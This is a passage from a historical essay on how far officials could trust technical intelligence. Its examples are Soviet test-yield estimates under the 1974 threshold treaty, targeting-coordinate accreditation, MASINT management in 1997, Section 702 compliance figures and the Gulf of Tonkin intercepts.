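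### The quarrel over the 150-kiloton limit

A treaty made the correction a political matter. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were observing it from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the fullest account of what followed. Neither man was a neutral observer. Gregory van der Vink had directed the study for the Office of Technology Assessment, and Christopher Paine worked for an environmental group whose scientists had set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. Both thought that successive administrations had used doubts about verification to avoid a complete ban.

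By their account, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which ran the American monitoring network, began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit as soon as the treaty took effect. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the yields needed a bias correction. The panel then recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be reasonably sure of never underestimating a Soviet explosion.

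Jack Evernden, a government seismologist who had helped to demonstrate the bias in the early 1970s, was blunter about this decision. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 and wrote that the government had set it "by bureaucratic fiat", despite evidence for at least 0.40 at Semipalatinsk. The published formulas make it easy to calculate the effect of this choice, although the government's secret constants would have given somewhat different figures.

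| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Reading for a 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk |
|---|---|
| None | about 470 kilotons |
| 0.20, the official value from 1977 | about 260 kilotons |
| 0.35, a value that independent seismologists used | about 170 kilotons |
| 0.45, the value that Evernden and Marsh preferred | about 130 kilotons |

The panel's caution amounted to a choice about which kind of mistake to risk, and that choice was built into a number that users of the yields had no reason to look at. With the smaller correction, a Soviet test exactly at the limit would look like a clear violation.

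Several kinds of evidence supported a larger correction. Explosions also produce Rayleigh waves, which travel near the surface and largely avoid the hot rock below. Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet explosions twice, once from P waves with the Nevada formula and once from Rayleigh waves with a formula they held to be valid for hard rock anywhere. The P-wave yields were three to four times larger. A correction of 0.35 made the two sets agree for the Soviet Arctic test site, and 0.45 did so for Semipalatinsk. The delay of P waves rising to the station at Semipalatinsk, another sign of the mantle's temperature, also indicated 0.45.

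Rayleigh waves also had a weakness, since an explosion can release strain already stored in the rock, which distorts the waves. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984) addressed this by calibrating only on tests at the Kazakh site that had released little or no such strain, and it too found a large bias.

The suspicion of cheating had some basis in the record. About two years after the treaty, the magnitudes of the largest tests at Semipalatinsk rose sharply, from about 5.8 to 6.2 on Evernden and Marsh's plot. Assuming the Soviet Union had been testing up to the limit in those first two years, it must have exceeded the limit afterwards. The Office of Technology Assessment also gave other explanations, including a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty and a possible decision to move large tests to Semipalatinsk from the Arctic.

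Officials described American yield estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Sceptics also argued that so wide a range made the treaty basically unverifiable, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, and Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300.

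The witnesses' statement was possible but misleading, because a 300-kiloton test had about a one in 40 chance of reading 150 or less. With the same spread of error, a 200-kiloton test would read 150 or less about one time in five, but five such tests in a row would all do so only about once in 2,500 attempts. A government planning to cheat could not know in advance which way the error would fall. Honest tests at exactly 150 kilotons would read above the limit half the time, so a single high reading could not prove either cheating or compliance.

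### The revision of 1986 and the assessment of 1988

In January 1986 the CIA changed its method of estimating the yields of Soviet nuclear tests. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon*, reported in the New York Times that the new method lowered the estimates by about 20 per cent. Panels of outside experts working for the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had recommended a change. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, opposed the change, arguing that seismic readings were not a sound basis for judging Soviet tests. Some estimates were still above 150 kilotons, but seismologists generally thought the excess was within the margin of error.

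On the published Nevada slope, a fall of 20 per cent corresponds to raising the correction by about 0.08, much less than the step from 0.2 to 0.4. The government raised its correction several times in that decade, so earlier revisions may account for part of the difference, or the new value may still have been too low.

The White House did not withdraw the accusation. In March 1987 the president's report to Congress again described a number of Soviet tests as a likely violation. When the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the record in May 1988, it looked at the whole set of tests instead of the worst cases. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit. All the Soviet estimates lay within the scatter expected, at the 90 per cent level, if no test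 had exceeded 150 kilotons. The office concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a yield limit and that the best estimate of this limit was consistent with the treaty.

The evidence could not exclude a test or two slightly above the limit, and the treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Even seismologists who rejected the charge of cheating disagreed over the figures. Calculations by Lynn Sykes and colleagues, which the Office of Technology Assessment reproduced, gave an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986. Evernden and Marsh, even with their larger correction, got a mean of about 175 kilotons for the largest tests since 1978. They attributed the excess to local rock, small errors in the formula or a larger bias than they had allowed for, but accepted that the tests might have been slightly too big.

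Administration witnesses told a congressional committee that the 1988 study was flawed. The committee asked for the technical evidence and, according to van der Vink and Paine, never received any.

### Calibration and the joint tests of 1988

Both sides in the dispute knew that calibration would reduce the error. Calibration means checking a measurement against cases whose true value is known, which here meant exploding bombs of known yield at the Soviet site and recording them at the usual stations. Once the treaty was ratified, the two governments were to exchange geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area. But the Senate would not approve the treaty, partly because some senators doubted that Soviet yields could be measured well enough, so the governments did not exchange this calibration data until June 1988. Many experts also doubted the value of Soviet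 figures that nobody could check.

The Reagan administration preferred a different instrument, CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electronics on the surface record how fast the cable shortens. A bigger bomb produces a faster shock wave, so analysts can work out the yield from the speed.

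This measurement also depends on a fitted formula and on the surrounding rock, although officials called it direct. At yields near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. For an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, the average estimate was 110 or 60 kilotons, depending on which milliseconds of the record the analyst used. Choosing the right ones required experience with tests of that size in granite.

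Government experts also disagreed about the plan. Gordon (1986) reported in *Arms-Test Curbs Set Off a Dispute* that the CIA called it "deficient", while other officials replied that CORRTEX readings would let the United States calibrate its seismic measurements, making the agency's longer list of demands unnecessary.

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. According to press reports collected by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at between 155 and 163 kilotons, over the limit, although the chief American negotiator said the test was clearly under it. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had put it at 140. All these readings were compatible with a legal test, because the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX was a factor of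 1.3.

The Soviet explosion followed on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated its yield at 113 kilotons by applying calibration curves derived before the test to its surface and body waves.

The American government did not publish the yields it received from Moscow, although the Soviet Union had agreed to their release. A Soviet journal printed a list of yields in 1989, and outsiders could match four of those explosions with recordings from Norway. The seismic signals agreed with the announced yields to within a factor of 1.3. Four explosions are a small sample, but *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), a reanalysis of tests at Semipalatinsk, also found a very good fit to yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

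In its February 1990 report on Soviet compliance, the Bush administration dropped the earlier charge of a likely violation and stated only that past evidence had suggested one. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

### What a reader of a yield estimate could see

An analyst who received a Soviet yield estimate in the early 1980s had more to go on than a reader of an intercept or a radar report, because the estimate could come with both a central value and a factor of uncertainty. The 150-kiloton test, for example, was estimated at 260 kilotons with the official correction. A factor of two around 260 gives a range of 130 to 520, so a careful reader would have seen that the test could have been legal.

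That protection weakened as tests accumulated. Random errors differ from one explosion to the next and tend to cancel out. If five tests each read about 260 and their errors were independent, the uncertainty in the average would shrink from a factor of 2 to about 1.4. The range would then run from roughly 190 to 360, which would exclude a correct yield of 150. But the wrong correction moved every reading in the same direction, so more data made the mistaken conclusion look more certain. Combining several types of wave has the same limitation. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of 2, would together be uncertain by a factor of 1.5, but only for the random part of the error.

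An analyst could have discovered the mistake only by asking how large the correction was and why. The studies containing that information were hard to get. In August 1985 the chairmen of the House committees on intelligence and foreign affairs had to write to the director of the CIA for copies (Hamilton and Fascell, 1985, *Letter William J. Casey from Lee H. Hamilton and Dante B. Fascell*).

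## What institutional assurance consisted of, and how much of it existed

Few readers of a yield estimate could write to the director of the CIA for the studies behind it, as the two committee chairmen did. An ordinary analyst had to rely on assurance, which has separate components, and an agency can have one without another. A test gives some idea of how often a processing chain errs, while a certificate shows only that somebody checked an operator's training.

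### Tests against known answers

Calibration gives the most direct support, and that support is stronger when there are more known cases and the next case closely resembles them.

The four Soviet explosions that outsiders could check in 1989 all agreed with the seismic signals to within a factor of 1.3. If a method fails in a fraction *f* of cases, it gets four independent cases right with probability (1 − *f*)⁴. That probability is still 5 per cent when *f* is 0.53, so at the usual 95 per cent level, four successes alone cannot rule out a method that fails half the time. Thirty successes without a failure would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to about 10 per cent, and 300 would lower it to about 1 per cent.

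Even a large number of cases provides little evidence about a target unlike any of them, as the use of the Nevada formula in Kazakhstan showed. Targets also change after the test. Countermeasures equipment, for example, depends on stored data about the infrared missiles it may meet. During the DoD Office of the Inspector General's 1997 evaluation of MASINT, one MASINT group told the inspectors that commanders had no timely way to identify new types of missile from signature data, and that nobody in the field could load new signatures into the equipment within 24 to 48 hours. Equipment that passed every test against earlier missiles might therefore fail against a new one.

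An agency that calibrates its own system also chooses the test cases, and it may unintentionally choose easy ones. In an independent evaluation, an outside body picks the cases, withholds the answers and scores every system the same way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates speaker recognition, in which a program judges whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. Reliable speaker recognition would help establish who was using a phone.

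Such a program can miss the wanted speaker, or it can raise a false alarm on somebody else. Its operators can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, so no single percentage describes its quality. An evaluator can combine the two errors into an expected cost:

cost = *C*ₘ × *P*ₘ × *p* + *C*ₐ × *P*ₐ × (1 − *p*).

Here *P*ₘ and *P*ₐ are the rates of misses and false alarms, *C*ₘ and *C*ₐ are the costs of each, and *p* is the share of recordings that contain the wanted voice. Suppose, with invented figures, that program A misses 5 per cent of the recordings that contain the voice and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the others, while program B misses 20 per cent but raises false alarms on only 0.1 per cent. Suppose too that *C*ₘ is ten times *C*ₐ.

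| Share of recordings with the wanted voice | Cost of program A | Cost of program B |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 0.0105 | 0.0030 |
| One in two | 0.255 | 1.0005 |

Program B is better for searching a mass of intercepted calls, and program A for checking a call that an analyst already has good reason to attribute to the man. But even program B would often be wrong in a search. If 1,000 of a million recordings were of the man, it would find 800 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

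An independent evaluation therefore measures a program's errors on the evaluator's recordings. The user has to supply the value of *p* and judge whether the intercepted calls resemble the test recordings in language, noise and equipment. The evaluation also doesn't cover the rest of the chain, including the person who attached a name to the voice sample.

### Accreditation of tools, people and programmes

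Some weapons fly to whatever latitude, longitude and height their crews enter. If those numbers are wrong, the weapon lands in the wrong place, and the crew has little chance to notice the error beforehand. The American armed forces call measuring such a position on an image "mensuration", and they had an unusually full set of checks on it. The 2009 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Coordinate Mensuration Certification and Program Accreditation*, since superseded, describes these checks.

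The checks apply at three levels. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which manages intelligence from imagery and mapping, validates the software. To pass, a tool's positions and its estimates of its own error must both meet stated performance limits. The tool calculates these estimates by error propagation, which carries the uncertainty of the inputs through to the result. For example, if an image is misplaced by about 3 metres and the measurement adds an independent error of about 2 metres, the combined error is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6 metres.

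The operator needs a certificate from NGA or an NGA-accredited programme. The training covers imagery, geodesy (the measurement of the Earth's shape) and the limits of the tool, and it must also cover the risks of using a tool for purposes that NGA has not validated. Similar training on the conditions under which a method had been tested could have helped readers of Soviet yield estimates.

NGA accredits the whole programme, including the tool, the measuring process, the training materials, the workplace procedures, the certified operators and how well these work together. It reviews the programme's documents every two years and reaccredits it every four, or sooner if something changes. NGA and the Joint Staff also periodically examine the coordinates that accredited organisations have entered in the shared targeting database.

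The Joint Chiefs define accreditation modestly, as a formal declaration to operate "at an acceptable level of risk". The programme gives a pilot good reason to think that the coordinates match the point the operator measured, to within a known error, but no reason to think that the point is on the right building. An analyst chose the building from other evidence, so even accurately measured coordinates can be those of a school.

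The rules also had gaps. Commands could let uncertified operators continue until the services' own programmes were accredited. Coordinates made before the first edition, dated 31 August 2006, were to be reviewed at the normal pace, and commanders could keep using them at their discretion. Methods that used no validated tool fell outside the rules altogether. But in the 2009 edition the Joint Chiefs ended an exemption for forward observers and the controllers who direct air strikes, extending the scheme to people working under fire. The document is strong evidence of what the Joint Chiefs required, but only an audit could show how far crews complied.

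### A manager for the whole discipline

NGA could run this scheme because it was a functional manager, a body with authority to set standards for one discipline across many organisations. Without such a body, each service writes its own course, and a commander who receives a specialist from another service cannot tell what that specialist's certificate means. A functional manager can also notice when two organisations measure the same thing differently.

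The Central MASINT Office held this role for MASINT from 1993, with much the same formal powers but a far weaker position. According to the inspectors, the directors of the NSA and of NGA's predecessor, the imagery agency, represented their disciplines on the senior board that shaped military intelligence policy, but the director of the MASINT office had no seat on it. He worked two levels below the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which housed the office, and did not control the office's main budget. The office's first managers had estimated that the work needed about 100 people, but by 1997 the office had 38 authorised posts and had filled 30 of them.

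Having a functional manager gives users a standard and someone responsible for it. Users still need evidence that the specialists meet the standard, and a manager without staff cannot collect that evidence.

### How a report can state its own uncertainty

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's definition of mensuration for targeting, staff must understand and report the errors in both the image and the measurement. Seismologists similarly attached an uncertainty of a factor of two to their yield estimates. The error in a location is usually shown as an error ellipse, a region on the map that should contain the true position with a stated probability.

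Suppose that two stations, each 200 kilometres from a radar, measure the direction of its pulses with a typical error of one degree, or about 3.5 kilometres at that distance. If the two lines of bearing cross at a right angle, the uncertainty is the same in every direction. If they cross at only 20 degrees, they are nearly parallel, and a small error moves the crossing point a long way along them. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ellipse with a 95 per cent chance of containing the radar is then about 70 kilometres long and 12 kilometres wide.

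The ellipse has to be reported with its probability. If an analyst uses the same measurements to draw an ellipse with a 50 per cent chance of containing the true position, it reaches only 17 kilometres by 3 and covers less than a quarter of the area. A reader who does not know which probability was used may think the location is much more precise than it is. The ellipse also accounts only for the errors included in its calculation. If the stations mixed the pulses of two radars, or one station had a faulty compass, the true position could lie well outside the ellipse, just as a wrong bias correction could put the true yield outside its stated range.

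A source description can record in words what an ellipse cannot show. For the radar on the northern coast, it might state that a program chose between two library entries that both fitted. For a phone, it might give the date on which a linguist last recognised the owner's voice. Without this information, analysts can hardly rate the reliability of a pulse or a phone number, as Air Force doctrine requires. However, a description can include only the problems the specialist is aware of.

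### People who can rerun, correct or recall a result

Some faults are discovered only after the report has gone out. Someone then has to find the original recording, repeat the work, correct the result and tell everyone who received it. For this, the organisation needs records of who did the work and which version of the equipment they used, and it has to keep people who can still do the work.

The mensuration scheme provides part of this. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff rules, certified staff enter coordinates in the targeting database using authorised producer codes, and the Joint Staff keeps a registry of those staff. A planner who doubts a coordinate should therefore be able to find the organisation that produced it. The 2009 instruction has no procedure for withdrawing everything a badly trained operator had produced, although the detailed criteria were in a separate NGA document. The scheme's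 designers chose to review coordinates that predated it gradually rather than recall them.

Answerable specialists add to a test score because they can notice that a case is unusual and say so, but they can also be consistently wrong. The Air Force centre that reported Soviet yields had a scientific panel, professional seismologists and a clear line of responsibility, and its estimates still ran high for years. Accountability helped when outsiders produced contrary evidence, because somebody had the duty to revise the method, but it did little for people reading the estimates before then.

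### Errors counted under Section 702

The fullest public count of errors in a signals chain comes from American surveillance law. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel service providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. Agencies do this by tasking selectors, and they had about 350,000 foreign targets in 2025.

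Before tasking a selector, both the agency that nominates it and the agency that targets it must judge that every known user is a foreigner reasonably believed to be abroad. An analyst must also have reason to expect foreign intelligence from the target. A joint team from the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) then assesses compliance at least every six months. The team reports to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to committees of Congress and to an oversight board (ODNI, 2025).

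That board, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), published the latest figures in April 2026, in a document that MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026) describes as a staff report. From June 2021 to November 2024, the rate of compliance with the targeting rules was at least 99.82 per cent at the NSA and at least 99.96 per cent at the FBI. In the previous two and a half years, the rates were at least 99.85 and 99.99 per cent. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, wrote that targeting compliance "continues to flirt with perfection" and argued that the report made a strong case for renewing the law, which was due to lapse that month.

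The 99.82 per cent compliance rate is based on the number of incidents, not the share of selectors that belong to the right person. Reviewers divide the number of incidents in a period by the average number of selectors on collection during it, then subtract the result from 100 per cent. If an agency has 100,000 selectors on collection and reviewers find 180 incidents in six months, the rate is 99.82 per cent. Incidents accumulate over time but the average does not, so the same performance measured over a whole year would give 99.64 per cent.

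An incident may be a wrongly tasked selector, a delay in removing a selector, a late notification, a paperwork mistake or the collection of too much material. Some incidents therefore involve a selector that belonged to the right person. PCLOB gives no separate rate for mistaken tasking.

Other mistakes never become incidents. An analyst might believe that a phone number belongs to a courier when the courier's cousin, a baker in the same foreign city, has had the phone for months. The belief may have been reasonable on the evidence, and both men are foreigners abroad. Unless somebody discovers the change and the agency fails to act on it, reviewers may find nothing to count, even though every report about the courier is wrong. PCLOB drew the narrower conclusion that the agencies overwhelmingly avoid targeting Americans, even by accident, and do not target foreigners without a valid intelligence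 purpose. The figures support that fairly well, though reviewers can count only the incidents that somebody has found.

The rate also changes for reasons unrelated to care. Executive Gov, a news site about the federal government, reported that NSA targeting incidents fell sharply in one review period during the pandemic, which the reviewers attributed to targets making fewer trips to the United States. In the same period, the FBI audited searches at only four of its field offices, compared with 27 in 2019 and 29 in 2018. Those audits cover searches of material already collected, not targeting, but they show how directly the number of errors found depends on how many people are looking.

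The legal oversight still has force. In February 2025 the court refused to approve the rules the NSA and CIA had proposed for handling and searching information collected under a new drug-trafficking programme. It gave them 30 days to fix the rules, approved a revised version in April, and ordered the government to supply random samples of searches with the reasons for them. The agencies could not waive this examination as they might waive an internal review.

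Its results are slow to be published. The assessment for June to November 2022 was dated September 2024, and ODNI released it in July 2025 in a shortened format that focused more on overall trends than on particular incidents. The assessment suits a legislator who wants to know whether agencies obey the law, but an analyst who relied on an intelligence report from 2022 would learn nothing from it about that report.

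### The Central MASINT Office in 1997

MASINT offers the best view of how much assurance existed in practice, because the Defense Department had written down its functional manager's duties. A directive gave the Central MASINT Office 18 responsibilities. In June 1997 the DoD Office of the Inspector General reported that, by the Central MASINT Office's own ratings, it was not fully operational in 16 of them.

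| The office's own rating | Number of duties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Not operational | 6 | Evaluating the performance of MASINT organisations; setting training standards; setting standards for MASINT systems |
| 25 per cent operational | 2 | Advising on future needs for MASINT systems |
| 50 per cent operational | 5 | Managing national collection requirements; recommending policy |
| 75 per cent operational | 3 | Tasking collectors; supporting research, testing and evaluation |
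| Fully operational | 1 | Protecting sources and methods |
| Not rated | 1 | Any other functions the department assigned |

The office rated only one duty, keeping secrets, as fully operational. Most of the duties that would have let a user judge whether to trust the product were not operational at all. No one at the centre was evaluating how well MASINT organisations met their customers' requirements, a year after the House staff had noticed that there was no measure of MASINT's contribution.

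An office that wants more staff may rate itself too pessimistically, but the other findings are consistent with the ratings. The inspectors interviewed more than 135 people at more than 60 organisations. Of the interviewees with MASINT responsibilities in fighting commands, 51 per cent had received no formal MASINT training. Representatives of two of the seven major commands visited did not know what a MASINT product was. MASINT specialists had no certification process, although imagery specialists did, and except in one Air Force unit the services had no way to track people with MASINT skills from one posting to the next. The office had deliberately given building a database for requests priority over training because it lacked the resources for both.

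Even that database introduced errors. Staff typed in each request, printed it and sent it by post or fax to a production centre, where somebody typed it in again. The inspectors warned of conflicting records and human mistakes. Because these records set out what customers had asked for, a mistake could lead to a sound measurement of the wrong thing.

Officials disagreed about the remedy. The inspectors wanted common training standards and a code in personnel files to identify people with MASINT skills. The office of the assistant secretary of defense responsible for intelligence replied that MASINT covers many technical skills, few of them unique to it, and that personnel officers could look at a person's previous assignments instead. The inspectors answered that personnel officers had no record of those assignments, and that no other intelligence discipline analyses the materials and waste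 that a site gives off.

Each side had a point. A certificate in spectral chemistry would reveal more about a particular result than a general certificate in MASINT, but without any record of who held which skill, a commander could not check either certificate.

The evaluation does not establish that MASINT results were inaccurate. The inspectors first planned to judge the whole process from collection to delivery, but decided this was too much for one report and concentrated on management and training. They did not measure error rates. The office rated its support for research, testing and evaluation at 75 per cent, so some systems probably went through serious tests before use. Some training bodies had also written good standards of their own, and the National Air Intelligence Center taught its own staff. An analyst may have had excellent grounds to trust a result from one of these places,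 but had no central standard for distinguishing it from results produced elsewhere.

### What changed after 1997

The inspectors asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for evidence by 30 May 1998 that the office would be fully operational in all 18 duties. The agency agreed that the office was falling short and agreed to work out how many staff the office needed. It rejected the proposal that the office report directly to the agency's director and offered no alternative. The Army also opposed the move and said it had no extra resources to give. With its overseers divided, the office was poorly placed to start performing its six inactive duties within eleven months.

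A wider review eight years later found a related weakness across all the disciplines. The presidential commission that investigated the intelligence failure over Iraqi weapons wrote in *Collection*, a chapter of its 2005 report, that the largely autonomous collection agencies answered to no central authority for the quality of the intelligence they collected. The commissioners accepted that each agency understood its own capabilities best, which is an argument for leaving technical standards with the specialists. They proposed boards of analysts and collectors to set priorities and evaluate how well collectors responded to those priorities.

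Those boards would have brought analysts closer to the people who ran the chains, and board members were to see all available collection capabilities, including sensitive ones. But a collector can respond promptly to every request and still return wrong results. Evaluating responsiveness would not measure the error rate, so the 2005 proposal did not supply the performance evaluation that had been missing in 1997.

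The 2009 rules on coordinates show that the same defence establishment could build strong assurance when it chose to. Coordinates were an easier case because surveyors can measure the true value of a position on the ground, the error is expressed in metres, and many people use the same few tools. An exhaust plume over a foreign factory has none of these advantages, because usually nobody can go and take a sample.

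### Tested reliability, answerable people and habit

The kinds of assurance provide two good grounds for trusting a chain. One is tested reliability, a measured record of how often the chain errs in conditions like the present ones. The other is answerable people, who can explain a particular result, reconsider it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. People also rely on a chain out of habit, because they or their predecessors always have.

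Habitual use of a system is evidence of its reliability only to the extent that its errors come to light. A user who quickly finds out when a result is wrong is informally testing the system each time. A commander who sends patrols to check every reported radar site will learn a good deal about the reports' accuracy over ten years. But if nobody ever learns the true answer, as with most Soviet explosions before 1988, ten years of use shows only that the reports kept coming.

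Measured coordinates have the strongest support, since the rules provide for both tested tools and certified people who can be traced. Before the scheme, coordinates depended on commanders' discretion. Specialists were answerable for seismic yield estimates throughout the dispute, but until the two governments exchanged data, the estimates' reliability was tested mainly at sites other than those in dispute. After calibration improved, there was a good case that testing had shown the estimates to be reliable, at least for large explosions at well-studied sites.

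Phone selectors have an unusual mix of assurance. Computers match digits almost perfectly, and under Section 702 lawyers, a court and an oversight board make particular people answer for each tasking decision. This strongly supports the claim that the agencies follow the rules. But the compliance rate does not test the claim that matters most to an analyst, that the named man was holding the phone. Officials still rely heavily on this material. PCLOB reports that Section 702 information contributed to 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025, up from 59 per cent a year earlier. Those shares do not show how often the information was right.

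Radar identification relies mainly on people who can be held accountable, such as Kroger's technical analysts. Their method gives good reason to expect careful work, but that is weaker evidence than a count of identifications that later proved wrong.

There is evidence that particular laboratories and units had people answerable for MASINT in the 1990s, and that some systems were tested during development, but not that the discipline as a whole had tested reliability or a common standard of competence. Users did not compensate with blind trust. When inspectors asked representatives in fighting commands whether MASINT was useful in battle, 55 per cent said it was not and 45 per cent said they did not know. Their main complaint was that the data came too late. They wanted results within a day or two, while one scientist counted anything within a month as timely. Many of these commanders had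 not relied on opaque measurements at all, so their experience provides little evidence of how often the measurements were right.

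## Four cases in which reliance on technical reporting went wrong or stayed in dispute

In four episodes, officials relied on signals and measurements they could not inspect, and enough came out afterwards for historians and investigators to identify the doubtful step. Two involved air or missile strikes, one helped make the case for a war, and one left American officials unable to agree on whether a nuclear explosion had taken place.

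### Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

On 2 August 1964 three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*, an American destroyer that was collecting signals along their coast. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported a further attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes and got Congress to pass the resolution he used to widen the Vietnam War. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the NSA, later reviewed the intercepts in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*. The agency had supported its official version with 15 signals reports. Hanyok found 122 relevant ones and concluded from them that nobody attacked the destroyers on 4 August.

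The error began at 16:27 local time, when an American listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, intercepted only the first part of a message about three North Vietnamese boats. The message contained the Vietnamese phrase *hanh quan*, which can mean a military operation but also a long march or movement, such as a boat's voyage. The fragment named no target, but Marines at Phu Bai, who knew what had happened two days earlier, took it for preparations to attack the destroyers and sent out a Critic, the most urgent class of report. Captain John Herrick, on board the *Maddox*, did not know that the Marines had inferred the target, and he told his superiors that he had information indicating an imminent attack.

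| Time in the Gulf, 4–5 August | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | Marines at Phu Bai warn of a possible attack on the destroyers |
| 21:40 | The destroyers are firing at radar contacts; Phu Bai reports that a tug is towing two damaged torpedo boats, one of them named in the warning |
| 22:42 | A North Vietnamese station files a message about losses and downed aircraft |
| 23:35 | The shooting ends |
| 01:38 | Navy linguists issue their own reading of the fragment behind the warning |
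| About 02:00 | Johnson approves air strikes |
| 02:33 | The NSA issues its translation of the message about losses |
| 10:30 | American aircraft take off |

The navy linguists at San Miguel in the Philippines had read the same fragment as an instruction to refuel one of the boats damaged on 2 August. This was close to the truth, since the North Vietnamese spent the night trying to get two crippled boats home. Because the rules gave alarming reports priority, San Miguel sent its refuelling report at a lower precedence, and it came out more than seven hours after the mistaken warning.

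The ships' own equipment also misled their crews. Radar contacts appeared for a few sweeps and vanished, and the sonar operators seemed to hear one torpedo after another. Pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats. Herrick and his officers eventually realised that the sonar was picking up the noise of their own propellers, reflected off the rudders whenever the ships turned hard. Within an hour of the last shot, he reported many doubts about the action. The crew could catch this error quickly because they could match each supposed torpedo to a turn of the ship.

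Officials in Washington had nothing like that for the intercepts. While they were asking the Pacific commanders for confirmation, the NSA issued a translation in which a North Vietnamese naval authority claimed to have shot down two planes and to have "sacrificed two ships". It looked like a report on the battle that had just ended. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and the military chiefs listed five grounds for believing the attack had happened, and two of them came from this one translation.

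Hanyok found several faults in the NSA's translation. San Miguel had translated the disputed words as two "comrades", which would mean two dead sailors, and nobody knows why the NSA changed them to ships. The NSA had also combined two separate messages. One repeated claims that fitted the fighting of 2 August. The other described an aircraft falling into the sea, probably an American flare that a distant observer had mistaken for a plane. The timing didn't fit a battle report either. The North Vietnamese filed the message about losses 53 minutes before the shooting stopped, and they first had to compose it, encrypt it and pass it up to the station that sent it, so its contents probably dated from before the destroyers opened fire. The NSA's analysts did not draw attention to the filing time, so readers in Washington saw mainly that the translation had arrived after the battle.

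The small team that produced the translation was working shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of its linguists were only a year or two out of language school. One of them recalled that the team could not tell which day the message described. Because the time of the intercept fell within the reported battle, they decided by what Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss", and readers of the translation did not see their doubt.

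### What the NSA left out, and the argument over why

Hanyok's most serious charge concerns the selection of reports after the battle. He identified 59 signals reports relevant to 4 August. An NSA chronology compiled that October used six of them, all of which could be taken to show hostile intent. The other 53 included the messages about salvage and an order to the tug to avoid the American ships. Hanyok thinks that people at the agency believed in the attack and explained away whatever contradicted it. He found no evidence of a conspiracy and no document setting out a plan, and the participants denied bending to pressure from the administration. He had to infer the motive from the pattern of selection, which is well documented.

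Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy, answered him in the agency's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). Giles accepted that there had been no attack on 4 August but denied that anyone had skewed the intercepts. He wrote that the October chronology was an internal history with very limited circulation, whereas the original reports had gone to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the military chiefs. He also argued that the agency had not hidden its uncertainty, since Johnson himself knew that the word might mean men or boats. Johnson's memoirs confirm that he knew. Giles also pointed to McNamara's 1968 testimony that he would have gone ahead without the intercepts. The timing gives this some support, because Johnson approved the strikes half an hour before the NSA issued its translation.

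The agency did pass on one important correction, in a summary issued two hours before the aircraft took off. It said later messages suggested that none of the three boats in the original warning had taken part. But the correction came at the end, and the writers followed it with a guess that boats from another base were responsible. By Hanyok's reckoning, those boats could not have reached the scene in time, and they carried no torpedoes. The same summary cited the faulty translation as confirmation that two boats had sunk, so readers could make good use of the correction only if they distrusted the rest of the summary.

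The Vietnamese text behind the disputed translation is missing, and the reason is also disputed. Giles suggested that the agency had routinely destroyed it, as its rules allowed for raw material. Hanyok (2006) replied in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* that a numbered translation and the technical supplements to two reports were also missing, and that these were finished products, which the agency had kept for other reports. He also quoted a December 1967 memorandum in which the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that the original traffic was still in storage. That makes routine destruction in 1964 unlikely, though it does not show what happened to the text afterwards.

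Giles also pointed out, correctly, that the absence of an intercepted attack order cannot prove that there was no attack, but it is still evidence against one. The Americans intercepted orders, position reports and exchanges between the boats on 2 August, but none of these for an attack on 4 August. If, to take an invented figure, a real attack would produce such intercepts nine times in ten, finding none cuts the odds of an attack to about a tenth of what they were.

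### The flash over the South Atlantic, September 1979

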